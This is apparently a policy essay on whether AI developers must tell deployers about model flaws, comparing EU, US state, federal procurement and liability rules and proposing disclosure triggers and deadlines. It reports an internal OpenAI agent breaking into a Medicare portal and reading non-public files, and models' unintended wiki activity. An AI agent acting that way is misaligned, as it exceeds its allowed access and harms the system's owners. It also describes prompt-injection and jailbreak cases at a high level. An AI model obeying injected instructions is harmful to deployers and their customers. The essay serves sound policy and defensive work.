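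NIS2 requires covered companies to report significant incidents to national authorities, with an early warning within 24 hours. They must also, where appropriate, inform customers of incidents likely to disrupt the service. If an assistant leaks data but otherwise works normally, the leak may not count as such an incident.

### Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act contained the clearest U.S. requirement to tell deployers about a discovered flaw. If a developer found that its high-risk system had caused, or was likely to have caused, discrimination, the developer would have had to disclose the risk to known deployers and the state attorney general. Lowenstein Sandler gives the deadline as 90 days after discovery.

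Colorado's 2024 act, including that duty, will not take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The state postponed the act to 30 June 2026, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), starts on 1 January 2027, although a pending legal challenge by x.AI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

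Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It defines a deployer as a company doing business in the state that uses such a tool. Developers must notify each deployer "within a reasonable time" of material updates and of changes to the tool's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation. They can put the details in public release notes, but only if they also tell each deployer directly that the notes are out.

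Unlike the 2024 duty, this one covers more than discrimination and has no fixed deadline. Developers also no longer have to tell the attorney general about the risk. The new duty makes it harder to justify mitigating a vulnerability without telling deployers. Suppose Example AI sells 50 Colorado lenders a tool that scores loan applications, and a hidden instruction in an applicant's letter can raise the score. Adding a filter that blocks such letters would change both the tool's results and its risk mitigation, so Example AI would have to tell all 50 lenders, even though they had nothing to install.

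Example AI may have to notify deployers even if it finds the flaw and doesn't fix it, though this is less clear. The law separately requires developers to make known limitations and risks available to deployers in a document. Once Example AI knows about the injection, it has to add it to that document, and the addition looks like a change to the tool's limitations. On this reading, the discovery alone requires a notice. Example AI could argue that it has nothing to announce because the tool itself hasn't changed.

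Most users of a general-purpose model won't benefit from the law. It excludes a chatbot that provides information or generates content if nobody markets or configures it for these decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids using it for them. ZwillGen, a law firm, expects most general-purpose chatbots to fall outside the law for this reason. A company that makes a component also has no duties if it has no actual knowledge that someone built the component into a covered tool. A lender that connects Example-4 to its own scoring software without telling Example AI therefore has no right to a notice from Example AI.

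Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the attorney general's department in the first year, so frequent enforcement seems unlikely.

The law voids contract terms that shift a company's own liability for discrimination onto the other party. It makes an exception for a developer whose customer used the tool in an unintended way, but only if the developer has met its documentation and notice duties, which gives developers another reason to comply.

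### Contracts with the US government

When a US agency buys an AI assistant, the agency is the deployer, and its contract can require notices. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued a standard clause for large language models on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies when language-model functions are a material feature of the purchase and the model will receive or produce government data.

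MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes two reporting deadlines. A contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning about it. It must also report a security incident that may affect government data as soon as possible, and no later than 72 hours after discovering it, then give daily updates until it is over. An injection vulnerability that nobody has exploited probably isn't a security incident.

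The June draft's duty was more specific. Contractors would have had seven days to report any change that weakened a model's safeguards or made its answers less accurate, and would have had to announce planned material changes 30 days ahead (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). The final clause still covers notices about changes to the model (Legal 500, *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026).

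A duty to report changes may not cover flaws that a model had from the start. Example-4 was already vulnerable to the injection at release, so discovering the flaw in March does not change the model. The filter that fixes it might count as a material change. A contractor might therefore have to tell the agency about the fix, but might not have to report the flaw if its supplier did nothing.

The notices go to the contracting officer, who manages the contract and may know little about how the agency uses the assistant. The agency needs its own way to get the notices to its security staff.

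The contractor also has to learn about the flaw first. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, as NVIDIA had argued it should during the consultation. If a contractor runs downloaded weights on its own servers, the weights' developer never handles the data and presumably has no duty to the contractor under the clause. Legal 500 advises contractors to write information-sharing duties into their supplier agreements.

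### Reports that only authorities receive

The laws for the most powerful models mostly require reports to governments. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to people's health. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, is five days.

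California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include only extreme events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A prompt injection that leaks a bank's emails would not qualify. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a deployer couldn't get one through a records request.

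SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Deployers can read it, but like a model card published at launch, it can't describe flaws discovered later.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, requires large frontier developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It doesn't require them to send deployers a copy of the report.

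These reports may help deployers indirectly, if an authority notices a pattern and issues a public warning. But an authority has no list of a model's customers and may need weeks to understand what happened. A developer that has just written a report for California or the EU has most of the information it needs for an advisory, and could send one the same day.

### Liability for a missing warning

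Liability law can also give developers a reason to warn people, because a developer that stays silent may be liable for later harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, so it covers hosted models that the CRA probably doesn't. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product.

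Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a missing software update that was necessary for safety and within its control. The directive doesn't require anyone to send a notice or an update.

A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. If the manufacturer still controls the product after release, the relevant time includes that period. Example AI measured the injection on 1 March, so it could hardly use this argument for harm that happened on 20 March.

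A developer that warns customers about a dangerous flaw but doesn't fix it may still be liable. Courts consider a product's instructions when they decide how safe people could expect it to be, but under the directive's recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

Only individuals can claim under this directive, so a bank can't use it to recover its own losses. The harm must be death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss or corruption of data the person doesn't use for work. Someone may have a claim if a hidden instruction makes their assistant delete their family photos, but probably doesn't, at least under this directive, if the instruction makes it send their private emails to a stranger.

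American law asks more directly whether the seller should have warned people. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned. A reasonable seller would do so if four conditions are met:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
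- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- A warning can reach them effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Example AI's API customers fit the middle two conditions well, since Example AI has their addresses and the customers can restrict their assistants. The conditions fit people who downloaded the weights poorly, because Example AI doesn't know who they are. Developers therefore have an awkward incentive not to collect contact details, because their duty to warn may be weaker without them.

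The first condition is harder to meet because a leak of emails usually causes neither injury nor property damage. Section 10 therefore matters more for a medical assistant or a robot than for a bank's AI system. State courts also choose whether to follow the Restatement, and not all of them recognise a duty to warn after a sale.

Courts have also not settled whether a hosted model is a "product". The Restatement's definition centres on tangible goods and excludes services. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling by one trial court about a consumer app, so it is weak support for a business customer of an API. If a model is a service, a customer could still bring an ordinary negligence claim,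 though the contract may limit it.

### The laws side by side

| Law | Who must speak | To whom | Trigger | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notices to deployers or builders** | | | | |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model | Companies building it into a system | Out-of-date documentation, or a request | 14 days for requests under the Code; otherwise no fixed period |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers | System doesn't meet the requirements | No fixed period; starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
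| NIS2, Article 23(2) | Covered services, including cloud platforms | Customers who may be affected | Significant cyber threat | Without undue delay |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developer of a covered decision tool | Each deployer | Material update, or changed limitations or mitigation | Reasonable time; starts January 2027 |
| GSA clause | Contractor | Agency's contracting officer | Material change, violation or security incident | 72 hours for violations and incidents |
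| **Reports to authorities** | | | | |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | First report in 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is at risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | State of New York | Safety incident | 72 hours; starts January 2027 |
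| **Liability for harm** | | | | |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No duty to give notice | – | Harm from a defective product | – |
| Restatement, section 10 | Seller | Identifiable people at risk | Substantial risk of harm | When a reasonable seller would warn |

Suppose again that the running example takes place in 2027 and that nobody attacks. Example AI would probably have to correct the documentation it offers to EU companies that build products on Example-4, if that documentation recommends the model for reading email. The cloud platforms might have to send advice to their EU customers. Example AI would have to notify the 50 Colorado lenders that bought its scoring tool. If a contractor had sold an assistant based on Example-4 to a US agency under the GSA clause, the contractor might have to report the filter as a material change.

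Most of the 40,000 API customers would have no right to receive advisory EX-003 itself. The publishers of the 3,000 derivatives would have the least legal protection. They benefit from Article 53 only if they also build the model into a system, and Example AI may be exempt from that article for free and open-source weights.

If a stranger then used the injection to steal a bank's emails, Example AI might still have no statutory duty to explain the attack to the bank. The theft would probably be too small to require the reports to California, New York or the AI Office. The bank might have to report the leak to its own regulators and tell the people whose data it lost.

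## Should disclosure to deployers be mandatory?

Most customers of a hosted model have no legal right to hear about its flaws. The case for giving them one has four steps:

1. Deployers carry the consequences when a model fails.
2. They can't discover most of its flaws themselves.
3. The developer pays for disclosure and bears little of the harm from silence.
4. Developers will therefore give notice too rarely if the choice is theirs.

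The best-known proposals for better disclosure don't make notifying deployers mandatory. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues) calls for outside evaluators to report flaws, and for developers to run disclosure programmes and protect evaluators from legal action. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) comes closer, recommending that users and the public hear about jailbreaks "when it is safe to do so". It also proposes an independent clearinghouse that would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo. Deployers would have to wait until the embargo ended. The clearinghouse could provide a basis for compulsory deadlines for fixes, but the proposal includes no compulsory notice to deployers.

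### Testing the argument

Deployers bear many of the consequences, as when an airline had to honour its chatbot's statements. Developers can suffer too: Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every customer after the dispute over one jailbreak. But the people with the least protection are often neither deployers nor developers. A bank's customer has no say in which model the bank's assistant uses and no contract with the model's developer, yet the assistant could send that customer's emails to a stranger. Protecting such customers is a better reason for a law than protecting the bank, which can at least ask the developer for a contract clause requiring notice.

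Some deployers can discover flaws themselves. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Universal jailbreaks work on many kinds of harmful request. A large bank could hire someone to do similar work. Most of Example AI's 40,000 API customers couldn't, and it would be wasteful if they did. If all 40,000 spent two days testing for injections, they would use 80,000 working days to look for something Example AI has already measured.

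A developer can have a financial reason to keep quiet about a vulnerability even when a notice would prevent more harm than it costs. Let B be the harm the notice prevents, s the share of that harm that would have fallen on the developer, and D the developer's cost in lost sales, support and legal risk. The notice is worthwhile overall if B > D, but the developer gains financially only if sB > D. In the running example, 10,120 recipients act on the advisory. If each avoids an expected loss of $200, B is about $2 million. If s is 5%, the developer saves only about $100,000. If the notice costs $500,000, the developer loses about $400,000 by sending it, even though the notice prevents about four times as much harm as it costs.

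A developer that stays silent also risks losing trust if the flaw becomes public anyway. If that has probability q and would cost the developer R, notifying deployers is financially worthwhile when sB + qR > D. With q at 30%, R has to exceed about $1.3 million. A developer with large business customers could easily lose that much, so concern for reputation may be enough to make well-known companies disclose serious flaws. It is a weaker incentive when outsiders are unlikely to discover the flaw.

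Fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from issuing notices. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could help plaintiffs prove negligence. They also point to SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI. OpenAI testified in support of the bill in April 2026 and later backed away from it, while Anthropic lobbied against it.

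It is hard to show that voluntary notice is too rare, because nobody can count the notices that developers didn't send, but the visible signs are discouraging. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its CVE policy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. This is indirect evidence about notice to deployers, but a company that doesn't answer the person who found a flaw seems unlikely to tell its customers about it.

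Outside pressure seems to help disclosure. After the US government's intervention over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Researchers who use it can tell other affected vendors, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons still requires a non-disclosure agreement.

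Large customers might not need a disclosure law, because they could write a duty to notify them into their contracts. But they would struggle to enforce that duty, because they can't see what the developer knew on a given date. A regulator with the power to inspect records could find that out.

### OpenAI's notice to the Australian government

A 2026 case shows how long voluntary notice can take. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a Medicare statistics portal and read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

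| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 days | OpenAI reviewed old agent runs and had documented the break-in by the end of this period |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew, but Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | Services Australia read OpenAI's email, confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |

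OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but Services Australia needed only five days to confirm the weakness and shut the portal, and could have done so in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

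A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have brought the email forward by 26 days. It would not have shortened the 55 days before 12 August or changed the address OpenAI chose. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Nobody acted on the email until almost 36 hours after it arrived. A law that sets a deadline should therefore also define what counts as delivery.

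The Medicare case was an incident, because OpenAI's agent had already broken into someone else's system. The email wasn't a flaw notice, because it described a weakness in Services Australia's own portal, not in a model the agency was using. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software and makes the first disclosure private by default. Emailing a disclosure inbox is a normal way to report that kind of flaw, but a poor way to tell a government about a break-in.

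The case is therefore only indirect evidence about notices to deployers, and it concerns one company. If anything, OpenAI had more reason to hurry than a developer with an unexploited flaw, because its agent had already got into the portal, which was still open to others.

### What disclosure did in ordinary software

Economists have studied how disclosure affects software vendors and attackers. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that decides how long a vendor gets to prepare a patch before a vulnerability becomes public. The length of that period affects how quickly the vendor produces a patch and how good the patch is, so the public body can set it to reduce total harm.

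Software vendors seem to release patches sooner when a vulnerability is disclosed. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) used records from the coordination centre CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, and found that disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment by nearly two and a half. As an illustration, a vendor with a steady 1% chance of releasing a patch each day would take 100 days on average, while one with a 2.5% chance would take 40.

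Attackers also respond to disclosure. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared vulnerabilities that became public immediately with those that vendors heard about first. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems, which detect likely attacks, at 960 firms. According to a course summary by Bhattacharya, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007. Immediate publication made attacks spread faster and reach more firms, and raised the risk of a firm's first attack on any given day. It didn't change the total number of attacks, because they also ended sooner.

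*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) studied 960 clients of a security company and found that immediate disclosure only slightly increased the share of targets attacked and slightly reduced the number of attacks. Writing for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra warned against concluding that limited disclosure is better. They think attacks ended sooner because defenders put countermeasures in place sooner.

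These studies compared publishing full details immediately with telling vendors first. An advisory that follows a short embargo and leaves out the attack text should help attackers less than immediate publication did. But the studies' data on attacks are almost 20 years old, and attackers can now use language models to work out an attack from a hint.

### When no complete fix exists

Disclosure helped in ordinary software partly because it pushed vendors to release patches sooner. That pressure is less useful when nobody knows how to remove a flaw, though it might still get a filter installed earlier. Attacks may also continue for months because no patch ends them, so Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that the total number of attacks stayed the same may not hold for models.

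Suppose recipients who act on a notice remove a share r of the total risk, and the notice multiplies attacks on everyone else by m. Total harm falls if (1 − r)m < 1, or m < 1/(1 − r). In the running example, 17% of recipients act. If everyone faces the same risk and those who act remove theirs completely, the notice reduces total harm only if attacks on the others rise by less than about 20%.

That is a narrow margin, but recipients don't all face the same risk. If the 17% who act account for half the total risk, because their assistants can move money or send private files, attacks on the others could double before the notice did more harm than good. A mandate should therefore make developers prioritize reaching the deployers with the most dangerous products, even if they reach fewer recipients overall.

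How much a notice would increase attacks is uncertain. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure* found that patched vulnerabilities attracted more attacks on average than either secret ones or published ones without a patch. This may be because attackers learn where to look from the patch, in which case a notice without a patch might help them less. But vendors may also patch the most attractive targets first, so the comparison doesn't prove that publishing early is safe.

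### Medical devices and cars

In the United States, makers of medical devices and cars already face this problem. In December 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on cybersecurity for medical devices already in use. If a vulnerability creates an unacceptable risk of harm to patients, the manufacturer should tell customers and suggest interim precautions within 30 days of learning about it, and distribute a fix within 60. If the manufacturer meets both deadlines, belongs to an information-sharing organisation and knows of no deaths or serious injuries from the vulnerability, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce a separate duty to report the correction to the agency.

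This guidance isn't binding, so the 30- and 60-day deadlines are only conditions for receiving a benefit. In December 2022, Congress added binding duties for new internet-connected devices. Manufacturers seeking approval must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities, including coordinated disclosure, and a list of the device's software components. They must also provide patches for critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible. The statute doesn't specify how many days manufacturers have to tell hospitals about a vulnerability.

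Car makers have firmer deadlines. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, and then has 60 days to write to the owners. If the repair isn't ready, the manufacturer must write anyway and send a second letter later.

Vehicle recall rules also apply to fixes delivered over the internet. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it hadn't filed a recall for a remote update that helped its driver-assistance system recognise emergency vehicles' lights. A model developer could similarly be asked why it fixed a vulnerability without disclosing it. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because its Full Self-Driving software sometimes broke traffic rules at junctions. That software relied partly on machine learning and failed only some of the time, so a recall system can evidently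 handle both.

| Requirement | Medical devices | Cars | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of owners | Sales records, and patient records for some implants | State registration records | Good for API accounts, poor for platforms and weights |
| Test for a defect | Unacceptable risk to patients | Unreasonable risk to safety | A success rate that varies with the product and wording |
| Something owners can do | Interim precautions, then a fix | Free repair | Restrictions, and sometimes a partial fix |
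| Authority that can investigate | FDA | NHTSA | None with the same role for ordinary flaws |

The biggest difference between cars and released model weights is that cars have a register of owners. A state knows who owns a ten-year-old car even after several sales, while a developer may never learn who downloaded its model. API accounts are much closer to car registration, so a notice duty could start with them and require platforms to forward notices to their own account holders.

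Car safety law has no precise test for a defect either. Car makers and NHTSA argue case by case about what counts as an "unreasonable risk", so the lack of a precise test for model flaws is less of an obstacle than it seems. But NHTSA has engineers, can order a recall, and regularly receives manufacturers' data on deaths, injuries and complaints. Without a comparable authority, a law on model flaws would leave developers to decide whether their own flaws were serious enough to disclose.

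### Too many notices, unclear duties and reasons not to look

A duty to announce every jailbreak would bury deployers in notices, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave produced many jailbreaks with simple techniques. It could also do direct harm. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect on attacks in periods with many new vulnerabilities, and suggest that attackers may target these periods because defenders are stretched. A law could limit the number of notices by requiring them only when recipients should change something, and by letting developers cover flaws that share a remedy in a single notice. For example, Example AI tested 20 wordings of its injection but needed only one advisory.

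Vague definitions are harder to avoid, and OpenAI's recent record shows how much they matter. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it publicly the next day, according to SiliconANGLE. But it classed its models' activity on a wiki as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about that activity for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI replied that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

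OpenAI published its own framework on 16 September. Tom's Hardware reports that it puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", though with an initial notice as soon as possible. A law could make these labels less important by requiring notice when the behaviour could cause serious harm and a sensible deployer would act on it. Borderline cases would remain, but a developer could no longer delay a notice by calling a flaw a research finding.

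Small developers and people who release weights for free have a stronger objection to mandatory disclosure. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model can't run a security team, and a duty to contact every downloader might deter them from publishing. It would be reasonable to require them only to post a warning on the model's page about serious flaws they know of. A complete exemption for small teams would go too far, because a model from two people can have a million users.

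A duty to disclose known flaws could also discourage developers from looking for them. The law could partly address this by treating a developer as knowing about a flaw a fixed period after it receives a credible outside report. The disclosure deadline would then start even if the developer ignored an email like Barton-Cooper's. Regulators could also require a minimum amount of testing, much as car makers must collect and submit complaints. But the most valuable tests are often inventive ones, which a developer could skip and still meet the minimum. The law should therefore limit how harshly it punishes developers for flaws that their own testing finds.

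### Choosing a trigger

In the running example, much depends on what triggers the duty to disclose. Suppose Example AI measures the injection on 1 March and knows of no attacks.

| Trigger | Result for Example-4 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploitation | No notice | Example AI has no logs from Bedrock-style platforms or private copies |
| Severity, set here at a 10% success rate | Notice probably due, since the measured rate is 12% | The interval of 9% to 15% leaves room for dispute, and the filter cuts the API's rate to 2% |
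| Recipients can reduce their risk | Notice due to API customers, platform customers and publishers of derivatives | Almost any flaw would qualify without a minimum level of harm |

Mandatory disclosure is easiest to justify once a vulnerability has been exploited, because attackers already have the information. But waiting for exploitation protects deployers only after someone has become a victim, and it rewards developers who can't detect attacks. A severity threshold allows earlier warnings. If severity were measured only on the developer's API, though, Example AI could avoid giving notice by installing a filter there that does nothing for 18,000 known recipients. The law would have to apply the threshold separately to each route through which deployers access the model.

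The best trigger for mandatory disclosure of a model flaw is deployers' ability to act on it, combined with a minimum level of harm. This rule also suits the secret jailbreak that no filter catches, because it would require notice only to deployers who could remove dangerous tools from their products, while a severity rule would require notice to all 40,000 accounts. If attackers are known to be exploiting a flaw, the law could shorten the deadline and require notice to everyone.

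### Deadlines and recipients

| Deadline from 1 March | Notice due | Situation on that date |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 4 March | No filter on the API, and no protection on the platforms |
| 14 days | 15 March | Filter on the API, corrected model still two weeks away on the platforms |
| 30 days, as in the FDA's guidance | 31 March | Both platforms already have the corrected model |

With a 72-hour deadline, attackers would learn about the injection before Example AI had protected anyone. With a 30-day deadline, a bank on a cloud platform would learn about it two days after the period when it most needed the warning. A 14-day deadline works better in this case, with immediate notice if attacks begin. A law could allow a short extension when a developer can show that a fix for everyone is only days away.

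Telling known customers partly amounts to telling the public, because 40,000 emails won't stay secret. But a law that required notice only to known customers would give Example AI no duty to people running private copies of the weights, and most API customers would never see a notice that was only posted on a public page. The developer should notify known customers and post a public notice, and cloud platforms should have to forward the notice to their customers. Forwarding would fill a gap that affects 15,000 customers in the running example and would take the two platforms little effort.

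### A safe harbour for prompt notice

The FDA's guidance rewards manufacturers for prompt notice, and a law on model flaws could do the same. A developer that met the deadline could avoid fines over the flaw, and courts could refuse to treat the notice as evidence of negligence. American federal courts already exclude repairs and warnings as proof of negligence, but generally only those made after the injury. That rule gives little protection to a developer that warns customers before anyone is hurt.

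The protection should cover the notice without changing the developer's liability for the product. Otherwise a developer could release a carelessly built model, email its customers about the flaws and leave them with all the losses. The protection should also apply only when customers can use the information in the notice, so a statement like "We have strengthened our defences" shouldn't qualify.

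Even a generous safe harbour might not be enough without a penalty for silence. Suppose legal risk accounts for $300,000 of the $500,000 that the notice costs Example AI. Removing that risk cuts the cost to $200,000, which is still more than the roughly $100,000 that Example AI saves by preventing harm. Leaving reputation aside, if a regulator has a 30% chance of discovering the silence, the fine has to exceed about $330,000 before Example AI saves money by giving notice. With a 5% chance, it has to exceed $2 million.
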